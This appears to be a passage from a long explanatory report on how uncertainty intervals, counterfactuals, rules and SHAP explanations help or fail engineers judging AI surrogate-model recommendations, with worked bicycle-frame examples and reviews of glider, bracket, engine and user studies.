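To calculate the weights, an engineer needs to know how likely the search was to propose each design. In some of the protein tests, Fannjiang and colleagues drew the designs from a formula that gives this probability directly. For a genetic algorithm like the one in MCD, an engineer would have to estimate the probability by running the search many times.

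### Unfamiliar designs

The surrogates in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, especially about a design unlike anything in the training data. Suppose five surrogates each predict the safety factor s from the down tube's thickness t in millimetres, using a straight-line formula, s = 0.4 + bt, with b between 0.78 and 0.82. All were trained on frames with down tubes up to 1.5 mm thick. For a 3.0 mm down tube, their predictions agree closely, ranging from 2.74 to 2.86. But in a full simulation, the chain stays fail first and the safety factor is 1.6. The predictions agree only because in every formula the safety factor keeps rising in a straight line as the tube gets thicker.

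Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that an uncertainty estimate depends on the kind of model, with more restrictive models giving lower uncertainty. In their illustration, a linear classifier is fairly certain about a point with no data nearby, while a more flexible quadratic one is not. An engineer could therefore build an ensemble from several kinds of model, although the models may still share a gap in their training data.

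The glider study shows how large the errors can be. Without calibration, the 95% intervals from an ensemble of five networks contained all 14 simulated values for 17.5% of ordinary test wings and 11.7% of wings taken from the extremes of the data. Calibration on ordinary wings raised coverage to 94.7% for ordinary wings but only 73.8% for extreme ones.

Local calibration reduced the gap. Fath Lipaei and colleagues divided the calibration wings into four groups by their average distance to the 20 nearest training cases, and calibrated each group separately. They multiplied the ensemble's estimate of its error by a factor that rose from 2.9 in the nearest group to 6.0 in the farthest. Coverage for the extreme wings rose to 91.1%, still below the 95% target, and their intervals became 55% wider. Coverage may have fallen short because some of these wings were much farther from the training data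 than any calibration wing, so there were no errors from comparable wings to calibrate with.

A distance limit also kept the search from going farther from the training data than 95% of the calibration wings. This excluded about 18% of the candidates, whether or not the surrogate's predictions for them were correct. Such a limit also cannot catch wrong predictions for designs close to known ones.

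A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to predict which designs will cause problems. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which wing simulations would fail. They scored each classifier by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed simulation as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 in tests on the original data, but 0.41 to 0.75 on wings that the search methods proposed. A warning system that works on ordinary designs may therefore fail on those proposed by search methods, where it is most needed.

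Disagreement between models can also be a false alarm. In one WingBench search, an AI agent put off testing a family of wings partly because an ensemble it had fitted disagreed with the main surrogate. When it later tested one of them, the lift-to-drag ratio was 24.89. The main surrogate had predicted 24.85 and the ensemble 22.91.

### Error that the interval leaves out

Calibration against simulated results measures only how well the surrogate reproduces the simulation. Tornado, the simulation program used in the glider study, does not model air friction on the wing's skin. For the wing with the least drag, the surrogate's upper limit was 29.8 newtons, and the new simulation gave 27.2, which is within that limit. Both figures leave out friction, so the real wing's total drag could still exceed the limit. Fath Lipaei and colleagues state that their 60 simulations do not test Tornado against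 wind-tunnel or flight data.

The same gap can reverse a decision about a bicycle frame. One of the builder's frames has a 90% interval of 2.06 ± 0.35, entirely above the required 1.5. The three frames that the builder broke had safety factors averaging 0.30 below the simulated ones, and subtracting this average moves the centre of the interval to 1.76. With only three tests, a 90% interval for the next frame's difference extends about 0.17 either side of that average. If this uncertainty is independent of the surrogate's error, the combined half-width is roughly

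√(0.35² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.39

The interval for the real frame is then about 1.37 to 2.15, which includes values below 1.5.

Choosing the best of many simulated frames can make this error worse, because the builder is likely to pick one whose strength the simulation overestimates. The final frame therefore still needs a physical test.

### Correct intervals, misread

People can draw wrong conclusions even from a correct interval. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) reviews several known misreadings, including the "deterministic construal error", in which people overlook the uncertainty and read the graphic as showing something definite. The cone on a hurricane map, for example, shows where the centre of the storm may go, but a reader can mistake it for the area the storm will cover. A builder could similarly misread "1.71 to 2.41" as the range over which the frame's safety factor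 will vary in use.

Another builder might treat the ends of an interval as hard limits. If a frame has a predicted safety factor of 1.86 and a 90% interval of 1.51 to 2.21, this builder would be certain that it will reach 1.5. But if the errors are normally distributed, the frame has about a 4.5% chance of falling short. If building a weak frame costs 20 times as much as rejecting a sound one, that chance is only just low enough to justify building the frame.

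*How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* also describes a "within-the-bar" bias, in which readers treat every value inside an error bar as equally likely. This mistake can be fairly harmless. For the frame predicted at 1.58, with an interval of 1.23 to 1.93, it would raise the apparent chance of falling below 1.5 from 35% to 39%.

When reading bar charts, people judge a value just inside the top of the solid bar to be more likely than one the same distance beyond it. If a bar rises from zero to 1.58, a safety factor of 1.40 would seem more likely than 1.76, although the two are equally likely. A builder would then underestimate a frame's strength and might reject a sound design. A dot with a line through it has no solid area to cause this bias.

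Even experts can confuse error bars that show different things, such as confidence intervals and standard errors. The most serious mistake for an engineer is probably to confuse the uncertainty of an average with the spread of individual parts. Suppose a builder breaks 25 frames made from one drawing, and their safety factors have a mean of 1.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the mean is 0.10/√25 = 0.02, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 1.56 to 1.64. The 95% prediction interval for the next frame is much wider, about 1.39 to 1.81. A builder who mistakes the first interval for the second would expect almost every frame to exceed 1.5, but about 16% would fall below it.

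The same mistake exaggerates the difference between two designs. If 25 frames from a second drawing have a mean of 1.66 and the same spread, the confidence intervals for the two means barely overlap. A random frame from the second drawing would be stronger than one from the first only about 66% of the time, but a reader who sees those intervals might conclude that frames from the second drawing are nearly always stronger. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) cites experimental evidence that confidence intervals lead people to overestimate the size of an effect, compared with prediction intervals. In one of its own experiments, people who saw charts of differences between social groups were less inclined to attribute the differences to personal traits when the chart showed how much individuals varied within each group.

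If a display leaves out the uncertainty, readers may still misread it by imagining a wrong distribution. A clear label can help. The label on the builder's display might be, "This range contains the simulated safety factor for 90% of frames like those in the calibration set. It is not corrected for the search and excludes simulation error."

### Comparing the displays

An experiment in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared 95% intervals, animated draws, density plots and quantile dotplots, each with and without the mean marked. Participants used the displays to estimate the size of an effect and to make decisions. Marking the mean slightly biased both the estimates and the decisions, as if people were paying less attention to the uncertainty.

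The displays that gave the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions. People apparently relied on shortcuts, such as judging an effect by the distance between two means, and may have used different shortcuts for different tasks. A firm that wants engineers to make better accept-or-reject decisions should therefore test displays on those decisions, not on how accurately people read values from a chart. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so engineers who use such charts every day might respond differently.

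## Which errors in a recommendation can each explanation expose?

An explanation can reveal that a recommendation is wrong only if it looks different from the explanation of a right one. Suppose 20% of a tool's recommendations are wrong, and a warning sign, such as a wide interval or an implausible rule, appears with 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being wrong given the sign = odds before × (rate among wrong ÷ rate among right)

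Seeing the sign raises the odds that a recommendation is wrong from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a 60% chance. If the sign appeared equally often with right and wrong recommendations, the chance would stay at 20%, however carefully the builder read the explanation. A missing sign is only mild reassurance, since it lowers the chance from 20% to 10%.

The builder also has to know enough to recognise the problem. For example, a rule that requires a thin tube for strength is a warning only to someone who knows that thin tubes are usually weaker.

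### Five errors

The table applies this test to five errors. The entries come from reasoning about how each method works, not from an experiment. They assume that an experienced builder reads the explanation but runs no further checks, and that the interval's width varies from design to design.

| Error | Counterfactual | Rule | Uncertainty display | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
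| The surrogate is inaccurate at this design | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Simulate the design |
| A requirement was left out | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Compare the design with an independent list of requirements |
| A manufacturing or physical constraint is missing | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Rebuild the design in design software and ask the workshop |
| The simulation used too small a load | No | No | No | Measure the loads in use |
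| The design lies outside the training distribution | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Measure the distance to known designs, then simulate |

An inaccurate surrogate can produce explanations that look normal. Suppose it predicts a safety factor of 0.4 + 0.8t for a down tube with a wall t mm thick, but a full simulation would give 0.1 + 0.8t. For a frame with a 1.5 mm wall, the predicted safety factor is 1.6, above the required 1.5, but the simulated one is only 1.3. The counterfactual is that the frame would miss the requirement with a wall just under 1.375 mm, and the rule is that 1.375 mm or more is enough. Neither looks odd, because the surrogate has the right slope and is too high by the same amount everywhere. A builder is more likely to notice the error if the surrogate has learned a wrong trend, such as thinner tubes being stronger. The uncertainty display gives a warning if the surrogates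 in an ensemble disagree, but not if they all make the same mistake.

The changes a counterfactual proposes may reveal a missing requirement. MCD's switch from steel to titanium would show a builder that nobody had limited the cost. A rule shows which output it concerns, such as "the predicted mass is below 3 kg", and a condition such as a very short top tube could reveal that the tool is proposing a child's frame. In both cases the builder has to notice that the requirement is missing. The interval around the predicted mass can't expose the omission, because it is the same whether or not the frame also has to carry a rider.

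Counterfactuals are best at exposing missing constraints because they give specific dimensions, which the builder can check against a supplier's catalogue and the parts that have to fit. A rule leaves out any dimension that hardly affects the prediction, but fit often depends on these dimensions. For example, the inner diameter of the seat tube may barely change the safety factor, so a rule about strength would probably not mention it, even if the seat post doesn't fit. An uncertainty interval may be wide for an impossible frame that is unlike the known frames. But it would probably have an ordinary width for a frame with a 1.05 mm wall that no supplier stocks, because that thickness lies between familiar ones.

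None of the three explanations can expose an assumed load that is too small. Suppose two builders use the same tool and it recommends the same frame to both, with a predicted safety factor of 2.06 and a 90% interval of 1.71 to 2.41. The simulations behind the surrogate applied a load of 2,000 N. The first builder's customer rides on roads and never exceeds that load, but the second builder's customer rides off-road and reaches 4,000 N. If stress is proportional to load, doubling the load halves the safety factor to 1.03 and the interval's bounds to about 0.86 and 1.21. The recommendation is therefore right only for the first customer, but both builders see the same counterfactual, rule and interval.

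Another simulation or a laboratory test at 2,000 N would repeat the mistake. The second builder needs to measure the forces on a bicycle in use, or compare the load case with an independent source. An explanation can sometimes help expose the error. If the load is an input to the surrogate, a rule can include it as a condition. If the simulation applied the load in the wrong direction, an expert might wonder why an important tube never appears in any explanation.

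An uncertainty display based on distance from known designs, as in a Gaussian process, gives the most direct warning that a design is outside the training distribution. A counterfactual for such a design usually looks the same as one for a familiar design, although a builder may recognise a 3.38 mm wall as extreme. A rule gives a hint if few known frames meet its conditions. But the rule "down tube at least 2.2 mm" also applies to a frame with a 6 mm wall, and its 8% coverage comes entirely from more ordinary frames.

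*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument with an invented military example. An image classifier identifies an enemy vehicle, and the explanation highlights its camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, so they suspect a mistake. Another vehicle has a new pattern that was not in the training data. The analyst can see from the high epistemic uncertainty that this classification may be unreliable, whereas an explanation alone could be meaningless or misleading. Tomsett and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows why an engineer might want both an explanation and an uncertainty estimate.

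Using all three methods also adds false alarms. If each method independently raises a false alarm for 10% of sound recommendations, 27% of sound recommendations will trigger at least one. Without an easy way to check these alarms, such as a single simulation, the builder may start to ignore them.

### The survey that prefers feature attribution

For diagnosing engineering models, Palar and colleagues recommend feature attribution, particularly SHAP, over counterfactuals and rules. They also rate a dozen local methods, in a table adapted from earlier work by one of them. These are some of the ratings:

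| Method | Ease of interpretation | Computing time | Assumes independent features | Accuracy of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Moderate | High | Not rated | Not rated |
| Anchors | Easy | Low | Yes | Low |
| LORE | Easy | Moderate | Yes | Moderate |
| SHAP | Easy | High | Yes | Moderate |
| iLOCO | Moderate | High | No | High |

The last method, iLOCO, measures how much the model's accuracy falls without a feature or combination of features. The ratings do not clearly favour SHAP, since iLOCO scores better than SHAP in two columns and worse in only one. They also can't show whether SHAP is better than counterfactuals, which do not attribute a prediction to features. The survey does not rate uncertainty displays.

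Palar and colleagues prefer SHAP mainly because it produces a score for each feature and works with any surrogate. They accept its computing time and imperfect robustness because it offers diagnostic insight and is easy to use. They present this as their own judgement, not as the result of a trial with engineers.

SHAP's separate scores for each input are a better reason to use it than its ability to work with any surrogate, which counterfactual search, Anchors and LORE share. Take the toy surrogate s = 0.2 + 0.8t + 0.5c, where t is the down tube thickness and c is the chain stay thickness, both in mm. Suppose the average frame has a 1.2 mm down tube and 0.8 mm chain stays, so its prediction is 1.56. A recommended frame with a 1.5 mm down tube and 0.5 mm chain stays has a prediction of 1.65. SHAP divides the difference of 0.09 into +0.24 for the down tube and −0.15 for the chain stays. The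 builder can see that the thin chain stays lower the prediction, which a counterfactual that changes only the down tube would not show.

SHAP can therefore help find a wrong trend in the surrogate, because the builder can check the sign of every score against experience. Palar and colleagues also describe comparing a feature's scores for two outputs, which can show why two goals conflict. For example, a builder could see that a thick down tube adds both strength and mass. But SHAP is no better than the other methods at exposing a load that is too small, because it also describes only the surrogate. The scores also don't show how much thicker the chain stays should be.

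Palar and colleagues consider correlated inputs generally harmless in design optimisation, where engineers can vary each dimension freely, but more of a problem in reliability analysis. The assumption of independent features therefore matters less here, but a surrogate trained on builders' own frames would still need care, because builders do not choose each dimension independently.

Elsewhere in the survey, Palar and colleagues write that no single method can reveal everything, and they suggest using several. They consider counterfactuals valuable for finding small changes that would move a design out of danger of failure. Their preference for SHAP is therefore best read as advice on inspecting a surrogate, and a builder choosing a wall thickness still has reason to ask for a counterfactual.

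### Rules and counterfactuals with intervals

The Calibrated Explanations method adds an interval to each explanation. *Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) describes both factual explanations, which relate the current feature values to the prediction, and alternative explanations, which show what the prediction would be with a different value. An alternative explanation might read, "If the down-tube wall were 1.8 mm, the probability of passing would be between 0.72 and 0.78."

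When the output is a pass or a fail, the intervals come from a technique called Venn-Abers calibration. It needs a set of calibration frames with known results and a model that gives each frame a score for how likely it is to pass. The procedure for a new frame is:

1. Add the new frame to the calibration set as if it had failed. Fit a curve that converts scores into pass rates and never falls as the score rises. Read off the new frame's probability of passing.
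2. Do the same as if the new frame had passed.
3. Use the two probabilities as the ends of the interval, p_low and p_high.

If a single number is needed, the method uses p_high / (1 − p_low + p_high).

Suppose the curve groups the new frame with nine calibration frames that have similar scores, seven of which passed. Counting the new frame as a failure gives 7/10, and counting it as a pass gives 8/10. The interval is 0.70 to 0.80 and the single estimate is about 0.73. With 99 similar frames, of which 77 passed, the interval would be only 0.77 to 0.78.

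The interval is narrow when many calibration frames have similar scores, even if their designs are quite different. A frame with a 6 mm down tube could get the same score as dozens of ordinary frames and therefore receive a narrow interval, so the builder needs a separate check for designs outside the training distribution.

For a continuous output, the method uses a conformal predictive system, which turns past errors into a full distribution for the new frame. The system adds each calibration frame's signed error (the simulated value minus the prediction) to the new prediction and sorts the results. With q calibration frames, if i of these values lie below the requirement, the probability of missing it is

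(i + τ) / (q + 1)

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the prediction is 1.58, and 34 of 99 calibration frames had simulated values more than 0.08 below their predictions. The probability of falling short of 1.5 is then between 34% and 35%, without any assumption that the errors are normally distributed.

The combination lets the builder set a target for the risk instead of the prediction. An ordinary counterfactual search starting from a weaker frame could stop as soon as the prediction reaches 1.5, where the chance of falling short may be about half. With a 5% risk target, the search would continue until the wall was thick enough to leave a margin for error.

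Even valid intervals do not establish that an engineer would make better decisions with them than without them.

Palar and colleagues warn that an explanation can also look more precise than it is. Errors in explanations, they say, can come from limited training data or from approximations such as using a small number of random samples. They consider limited data the more serious cause, because only more data can reduce the error it produces. A builder could train five surrogates on different samples of the same frames and run the counterfactual search on each. If the wall thicknesses needed for a prediction of 1.5 were 1.28, 1.33, 1.38, 1.42 and 1.49 mm, reporting only 1.38 mm would suggest far more precision than the data support.

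### Changes that would reduce uncertainty

An ordinary counterfactual shows how to change the prediction. Löfström and colleagues propose "ensured" explanations, which show how to change the design so that the prediction becomes less uncertain. They extend Calibrated Explanations with plots of how each change affects the probability and its interval.

Löfström and colleagues also sort alternatives by how they change the prediction. For a frame predicted at 1.58 with a requirement of 1.5, a change that lowers the prediction to 1.45 is a counterfactual, because it crosses the limit. A change to 1.53 is a semi-factual, because the frame still passes, and a change to 1.70 is a super-factual, because it moves the prediction farther from the limit. They add matching categories for alternatives with uncertain outcomes, called counter-potential, semi-potential and super-potential.

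The table gives invented results for one frame:

| Down-tube wall | Probability of passing | Single estimate | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm (recommended) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 2.4 mm | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 mm | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 mm | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A search for the narrowest interval would choose the 0.6 mm wall, which is almost certain to fail. Löfström and colleagues therefore propose a ranking measure that balances uncertainty against probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is the average of the estimated probability of passing and one minus the interval width. The 1.8 mm wall then ranks first with 0.84, ahead of the 2.4 mm wall with 0.76, although the thicker wall has a slightly higher estimated probability.

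An ensured explanation can help a builder who is free to choose a more familiar design. But it does not reduce the uncertainty about the recommended frame, because the narrower interval belongs to a different frame. A builder who wants the original 1.5 mm frame should simulate it.

Ensured explanations of a predicted safety factor need intervals whose width varies between designs, since otherwise no change could narrow them.

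Löfström and colleagues use example plots to illustrate the usefulness of ensured explanations. They claim the new explanations, the ranking measure and the plotting tools as contributions, but not a trial with engineers.

### Counterfactuals built on uncertainty estimates

Sokol and colleagues use uncertainty to search for counterfactuals. Researchers want a counterfactual to be close to the original and to have many other properties, such as resembling real data and being clearly on the desired side of the decision boundary. Methods usually handle these properties with separate measures. Sokol and colleagues argue that a search can cover them with just aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and distance.

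They estimate both kinds of uncertainty from an ensemble of classifiers that each give a probability of passing. The calculation uses entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a pass or fail that is equally likely either way:

- total uncertainty = entropy of the average probability
- aleatoric uncertainty = average of the classifiers' separate entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

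The table shows three frames assessed by an ensemble of four.

| Probabilities of passing | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average probability is 0.5 for the first two frames, but for different reasons. All four classifiers give the first frame a probability near 0.5, so it probably lies near the limit. Their predictions for the second frame conflict, which suggests that the training data included too few similar frames. Only the third frame would make a good counterfactual, because all four classifiers predict with high confidence that it passes.

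For a bicycle builder, this kind of search would tend to avoid a frame predicted at exactly 1.5 and return one with more margin. This makes it more suitable for finding a design to build than for explaining the surrogate. The search could also catch some designs outside the training distribution, as long as the classifiers disagree about them.

Sokol and colleagues tested two versions of a counterfactual method on tabular datasets, one using only uncertainty and the other also using distance. They report that both versions, though simple, were highly competitive with established methods on computed measures of counterfactual quality. These measures do not show whether an engineer would choose better designs. Sokol and colleagues also caution that methods for estimating uncertainty reliably are still at an early stage.

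A simpler safeguard is to choose the counterfactual from known designs, as Zhu and colleagues do by using the nearest training case with a different label. For a frame, the builder would then see a design that already has a simulated safety factor, so the surrogate's error would not affect the counterfactual's safety factor. However, the nearest known frame may differ in many dimensions, and the simulation could still have used the wrong load.

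### Remaining life of aircraft engines

The closest of these combinations to engineering practice is in *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework* (Andringa, Baptista and Santos, 2025), from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). The paper uses a neural network for sequences to predict how many more cycles an aircraft engine can run before it fails. The network gives a distribution of possible remaining lives instead of a single number. The data come from C-MAPSS, a standard set of simulated sensor records from engines that run until failure.

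Andringa and colleagues generate two kinds of counterfactual from records held back from training. One changes the sensor inputs so that the predicted life becomes longer or shorter. The other, adapted from earlier work, changes the inputs so that the prediction becomes less uncertain. The researchers add the less uncertain counterfactuals to the training data.

After this addition, the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, fell from 9.56 to 8.47 cycles, or about 11%. The researchers also report a 5% improvement in a measure that counts a prediction as correct if it is within 20% of the true remaining life, such as between 40 and 60 cycles for an engine with 50 left. Extra records can improve a model by themselves, so crediting these gains to the counterfactuals requires a comparison with a model that received the same held-back records unaltered.

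The other kind of counterfactual is meant to guide maintenance. Andringa and colleagues give the example of a maintenance action that raises a temperature by 1 °F, and say the counterfactual reveals that this extended the engine's life by 30 cycles. But the counterfactual shows only that the model predicts 30 more cycles, and the temperature may be just a symptom of wear. The model's error of 8.47 cycles doesn't show whether the action would extend the engine's life either, because it measures predictions for recorded engines, not the effects of maintenance.

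Andringa and colleagues use their own proposed visual tools to assess how interpretable the counterfactuals are. Their accuracy results measure the model's performance, not the decisions of maintenance engineers. Researchers could test the temperature example directly by applying the maintenance action to some engines but not others and comparing how long they last.

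## Do these explanations help people accept good advice and reject bad advice?

An explanation that could expose an error does not help if the reader ignores it, misunderstands it or takes it as a reason to stop checking. To measure an explanation's effect, researchers give one group advice with the explanation and another group the same advice without it. They then count how often each group accepts right and wrong advice.

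### Engineers choosing between brackets

Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, asked 90 people to choose between brackets that support a jet engine during handling. All had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics. Most were students, and only five were working professionals. The brackets came from 381 designs that engineers had submitted to a General Electric competition.

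Each participant saw 30 pairs of brackets. The screen showed a 3D model of each bracket, its simulated deformation under load, and a graph of its mass and maximum displacement. A second experiment added a third objective, the time needed to print the bracket in metal. The screen also marked which bracket in each pair a model trained on many designs had suggested, and participants knew that the suggestions could be wrong.

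No such model existed, so the researchers ranked the brackets themselves by finding those that no other bracket dominated, removing them, and repeating the process on the rest. In 21 of the 30 pairs, one bracket ranked higher, and the suggestion was right for 15 of these and wrong for six. In the other nine, the two brackets had the same rank and the suggestion was arbitrary. The table gives the median results.

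| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when one bracket was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better bracket when the suggestion was right | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose the better bracket when the suggestion was wrong | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Followed the suggestion between equivalent brackets | 78% | 45% | 44% |

Of the suggestions in the 21 pairs, 15 were right, so someone who always chose the better bracket would follow 71% of them. The participants followed fewer. With two objectives, the medians correspond to rejecting about four of the 15 right suggestions and accepting one of the six wrong ones, so underreliance caused most of the mistakes. The difference between 73% and 83% was statistically significant when the researchers compared each person's two scores, but not in a regression that also accounted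 for differences between the pairs. With three objectives, they found no significant difference.

Some of the rejections may have been sound engineering decisions. When the suggested bracket was lighter but deformed more, participants often chose the stiffer one. The ranking weights all objectives equally, but several participants prioritised strength because the bracket was for an aircraft. Nandy and colleagues accept that low accuracy sometimes reflected different priorities rather than a lack of skill.

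Participants knew roughly how often the tool was right. In the groups without explanations, their median estimate was 70%, and the actual figure was 71%. They had difficulty telling which suggestions were wrong, and a published accuracy figure would not have helped with that. The experiments had no group that worked without suggestions, so they cannot show whether the tool improved decisions. Accepting every suggestion would have given 71% accuracy, and the median participant reached about 76%.

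When the two brackets in a pair were ranked as equivalent, participants with two objectives followed 78% of the tool's arbitrary suggestions. They did so most often when the brackets differed a lot in both mass and displacement, which made the trade-off hard to judge. Following these suggestions did not lead to a worse choice by the researchers' ranking, but it let the suggestion determine whether the part would be light or stiff, and an engineer might want to make that choice deliberately.

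With three objectives, the rate was close to the 50% expected by chance. Many of these participants described working through the objectives in their own order of importance. But the two experiments used different people and different pairs, and took place more than two years apart, so the third objective may not explain the difference in results. When the researchers counted nearly equal brackets as equal, the results for equivalent pairs still held with two objectives but became inconclusive with three.

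About half of the participants in the second experiment also received an explanation, which was an example of another bracket that the tool would have suggested. The example was chosen at random from brackets with the same rank as the suggested one. The researchers found no evidence that the examples changed which suggestions participants followed or how accurate participants were. Fifteen participants said the examples helped and 14 said they didn't. One participant worked out that the tool gave every objective equal weight but still had fairly low accuracy, probably because this person continued to put one objective first.

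The experiment could have missed a useful effect. The smallest difference between two groups that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of independent decisions in each group. About 28 people with six wrong suggestions each make 168 decisions. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so with a modest correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 112 independent ones. If people accept 30% of wrong suggestions, the smallest detectable difference is then about 17 percentage points. An explanation that cut overreliance from 30% to 20% would probably not have produced a significant result.

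### What engineers check for themselves

Example brackets are not counterfactuals, rules or uncertainty displays, and they did not let participants check the tool's ranking. Interviews with working engineers suggest what they would want instead. In *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do before others build it, from regulated fields such as aerospace, cars and medical devices. They asked about language tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. Seven of the engineers used such tools, and three had stopped using them.

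Nine of the ten said the tools' outputs lacked transparency. One engineer found that a diagram left out interactions between a car's braking system and its central controller, and nothing indicated why. Another found that a tool had assumed a default delay before a medical device passed on an alert.

The engineers therefore treated each diagram as a rough draft. They compared it with hand-drawn diagrams, traced its elements back to the written requirements, and held review meetings with safety experts. This checking extended one project's design work from a planned two weeks to nearly six. Another engineer reported that checking the tool's output took longer than doing the work by hand would have.

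The tools' mistakes must have caused some of the delays that Shah and colleagues attribute to the lack of explanations. One tool confused a power-grid load balancer, which redistributes electrical power, with the computer-network equipment of the same name. An engineer would have to correct the resulting diagram however well the tool explained it.

The engineers most wanted to click on part of a diagram and see which requirement had produced it. They also asked for reasons that used the terms and standards of their field, and for warnings about missing safety requirements. Some wanted to change a requirement and see the new diagram immediately, which is close to exploring counterfactuals by hand. A bicycle builder could do the same by moving a slider for the wall thickness and watching the predicted safety factor.

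Shah and colleagues report what ten interviewees, recruited through LinkedIn, said they needed. They did not test whether any of these features would help engineers find more mistakes.

### Understanding one output and predicting the next

Studies comparing rules and counterfactuals among other users have had mixed results, even on whether the explanations help people understand a model. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and were getting advice on their insulin dose. One group saw rules, for example that the advised dose was lower because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have been normal above 30 degrees. A second group saw two similar past situations, one for each dose, and a third saw only the advice. The second half of each rule works like a counterfactual, so the experiment tested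 a mixture of rules and counterfactuals.

In the first experiment, with 45 people, those who saw rules were better at naming the factor that decided the advice. The group without explanations did this correctly nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of what the system would advise in new situations. Participants who saw rules felt that they understood the system better, but how well people thought they understood it did not correlate with their test results.

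Similarly, a builder given the rule for steel frames with thick down tubes could name the two features that matter for this prediction and still be unable to predict the result for a titanium frame. The students Ribeiro and colleagues tested with anchors did predict a model's outputs accurately, but they could answer "I don't know" when a rule did not seem to apply.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared counterfactuals more directly. They recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. The task resembles predicting a safety factor, since both produce a continuous number from a table of features. The AI's predictions explained about 77% of the variation in prices.

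The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first saw no explanation, and the second saw a SHAP score for each feature. The third saw an ordinary counterfactual, which gave exact feature values that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which used the method of Maragno and colleagues to give a range for each feature instead of an exact value.

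For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation assigned to their group, then estimated the true price. Only the group with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. On the researchers' standardised scale, the reduction was 0.164 with interval counterfactuals (p < 0.05), 0.123 with ordinary counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and 0.097 with SHAP scores.

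In Röber and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary counterfactual gave three-quarters of the improvement that interval explanations gave, and the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. These results do not support their conclusion that interval explanations are clearly superior. The experiment gives a reason to try ranges, but it does not show that a builder would decide better with "1.19 to 1.39 mm" than with "1.29 mm".

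For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing the prediction or an explanation. The four groups did about equally well on both estimates. As with the insulin advice, people had not learned enough from the explanations to predict the model's next output.

This limits what one explanation can do for an engineer, but engineers seldom need to predict the surrogate's output, since running it takes a fraction of a second. The first result is more useful, because an engineer also has to judge the true value while seeing the prediction.

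People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanation works best. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six confusing situations in automated homes and offices, such as a lamp that would not reach full brightness. Participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. For the lamp, the causal explanation was that the brightness was at 70% because only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that it would be at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector.

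Participants did not clearly favour either causal or counterfactual explanations. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the counterfactual named something they could do. They found the causal wording much easier, rating it 4.2 on average against 2.9, but rated the content of the two types about equally. A builder who wants to fix a frame might therefore prefer a counterfactual, while someone approving dozens of frames in an afternoon might not. Trapp and colleagues told participants that all the explanations were correct, and did not measure how accurately they made decisions or whether they followed advice.

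### When people accept more advice

In the second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, 45 new participants chose an insulin dose after seeing the system's advice, which was right two times in three. They had already seen the system make mistakes while practising with feedback. Both explanation groups followed the advice significantly more often than the group without explanations but did not make significantly more correct decisions.

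Both results can occur together. Suppose a person receives ten right and five wrong pieces of advice, and always finds the right dose after rejecting wrong advice.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 15 |
| With explanations | 9 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 11 of 15 |

The person follows 12 pieces of advice instead of ten, and the extra right decision cancels out the extra wrong one.

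The evidence is stronger for examples than for rules. The difference between rules and no explanation had a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, after Van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rules group who followed the advice only a third of the time. Including this person changed the result. Their main measure of persuasion also combined right and wrong advice, so it does not show directly how much wrong advice each group accepted.

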